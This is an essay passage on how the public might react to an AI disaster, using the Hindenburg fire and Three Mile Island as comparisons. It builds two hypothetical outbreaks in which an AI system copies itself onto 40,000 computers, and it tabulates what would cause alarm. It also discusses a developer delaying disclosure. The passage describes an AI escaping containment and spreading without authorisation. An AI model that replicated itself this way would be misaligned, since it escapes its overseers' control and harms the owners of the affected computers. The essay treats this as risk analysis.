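Futurism quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who fears that an AI disaster could do to the technology what the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 did to airships. iDNES.cz's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají katastrofickou událost*, a Czech summary of an Axios report, says that many experts expect a serious incident within six to twelve months and that it could turn an already distrustful public against AI's leaders and Trump.

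Halting a useful technology can lead to deaths. If Poberejsky and Gex are even partly right about how many deaths more reactors would have prevented, excessive fear of nuclear power may have done far more harm than the accident. An overreaction to AI could similarly delay better medicines or safer cars.

A contained outbreak is unlikely to have such an effect by itself. The *Hindenburg* burned in front of cameras and killed dozens of people, and airships already faced competition from airplanes. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Both technologies were already commercially vulnerable when the accidents happened, while demand for AI is growing. The more realistic danger is a poorly aimed backlash, such as one that blocks local data centers while developers continue to test dangerous models without adequate containment.

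### Two outbreaks with the same damage

Much could depend on timing. In each of two hypothetical outbreaks, an AI system copies itself onto 40,000 computers over ten days. Removing the copies costs $200 million, and nobody dies.

In the first, the developer and several cloud companies discover the copies early and work quietly with the government. They announce the outbreak three weeks after it ends, with a joint report on what went wrong.

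In the second scenario, a hospital finds a copy on the first day and tells the press. The developer says on day three that it has removed every copy, but on day five investigators find more in another country. The government advises people to disconnect home devices and avoid online banking. A White House spokesman calls this a precaution, while a well-known researcher says on television that nobody can know how many copies remain. On day ten the government declares the outbreak over, but the researcher disagrees.

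| Feature | Disclosed after containment | Unresolved for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| *Favors alarm* | | |
| Dreaded and unfamiliar | Yes | Yes |
| Danger the public knows is unresolved | No | Yes |
| Advice that changes what people do | No | Yes |
| Contradictory statements during the event | No | Yes |
| Live coverage | No | Yes |
| A place to protest | Partly | Partly |
| A familiar story | Yes | Yes |
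| Organized opposition | Yes | Yes |
| *Favors habituation* | | |
| Many earlier incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure after the event | Yes | No |
| Repair that looks easy | Yes | No |
| Rising demand for the product | Yes | Yes |
| Partisan division | Yes | Yes |
| No licensing process with veto points | Yes | Yes |

Of the eight features that favor alarm, the first outbreak has three and part of a fourth, much like the Browns Ferry fire. The second has seven and part of the eighth, close to Three Mile Island. These counts treat every feature as equally important, which is surely wrong, but the outbreaks differ mainly in the four features that set Three Mile Island apart from earlier accidents. All four depend on the public learning about the danger before it is over.

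The first outbreak would therefore be a good candidate for inoculation, and the second would probably cause alarm. The second would also cost more, because disconnecting would lead to lost business and missed appointments, just as the evacuation added to the cost of Three Mile Island. Whether the alarm would last is harder to predict. The features that favor habituation would remain after day ten, and without a licensing process, Congress would have to create new powers while people were still paying attention.

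A developer could not simply choose the first outcome. The July attack had one main victim, and that was enough to make it public. Thousands of people might notice copies on 40,000 computers, so the further an outbreak spread, the harder it would be to keep quiet until it was over. Secrecy could also fail partway through. Met Ed lost the state's trust in about nine hours, and a company that had known about escaped copies for a week would have much more to explain.
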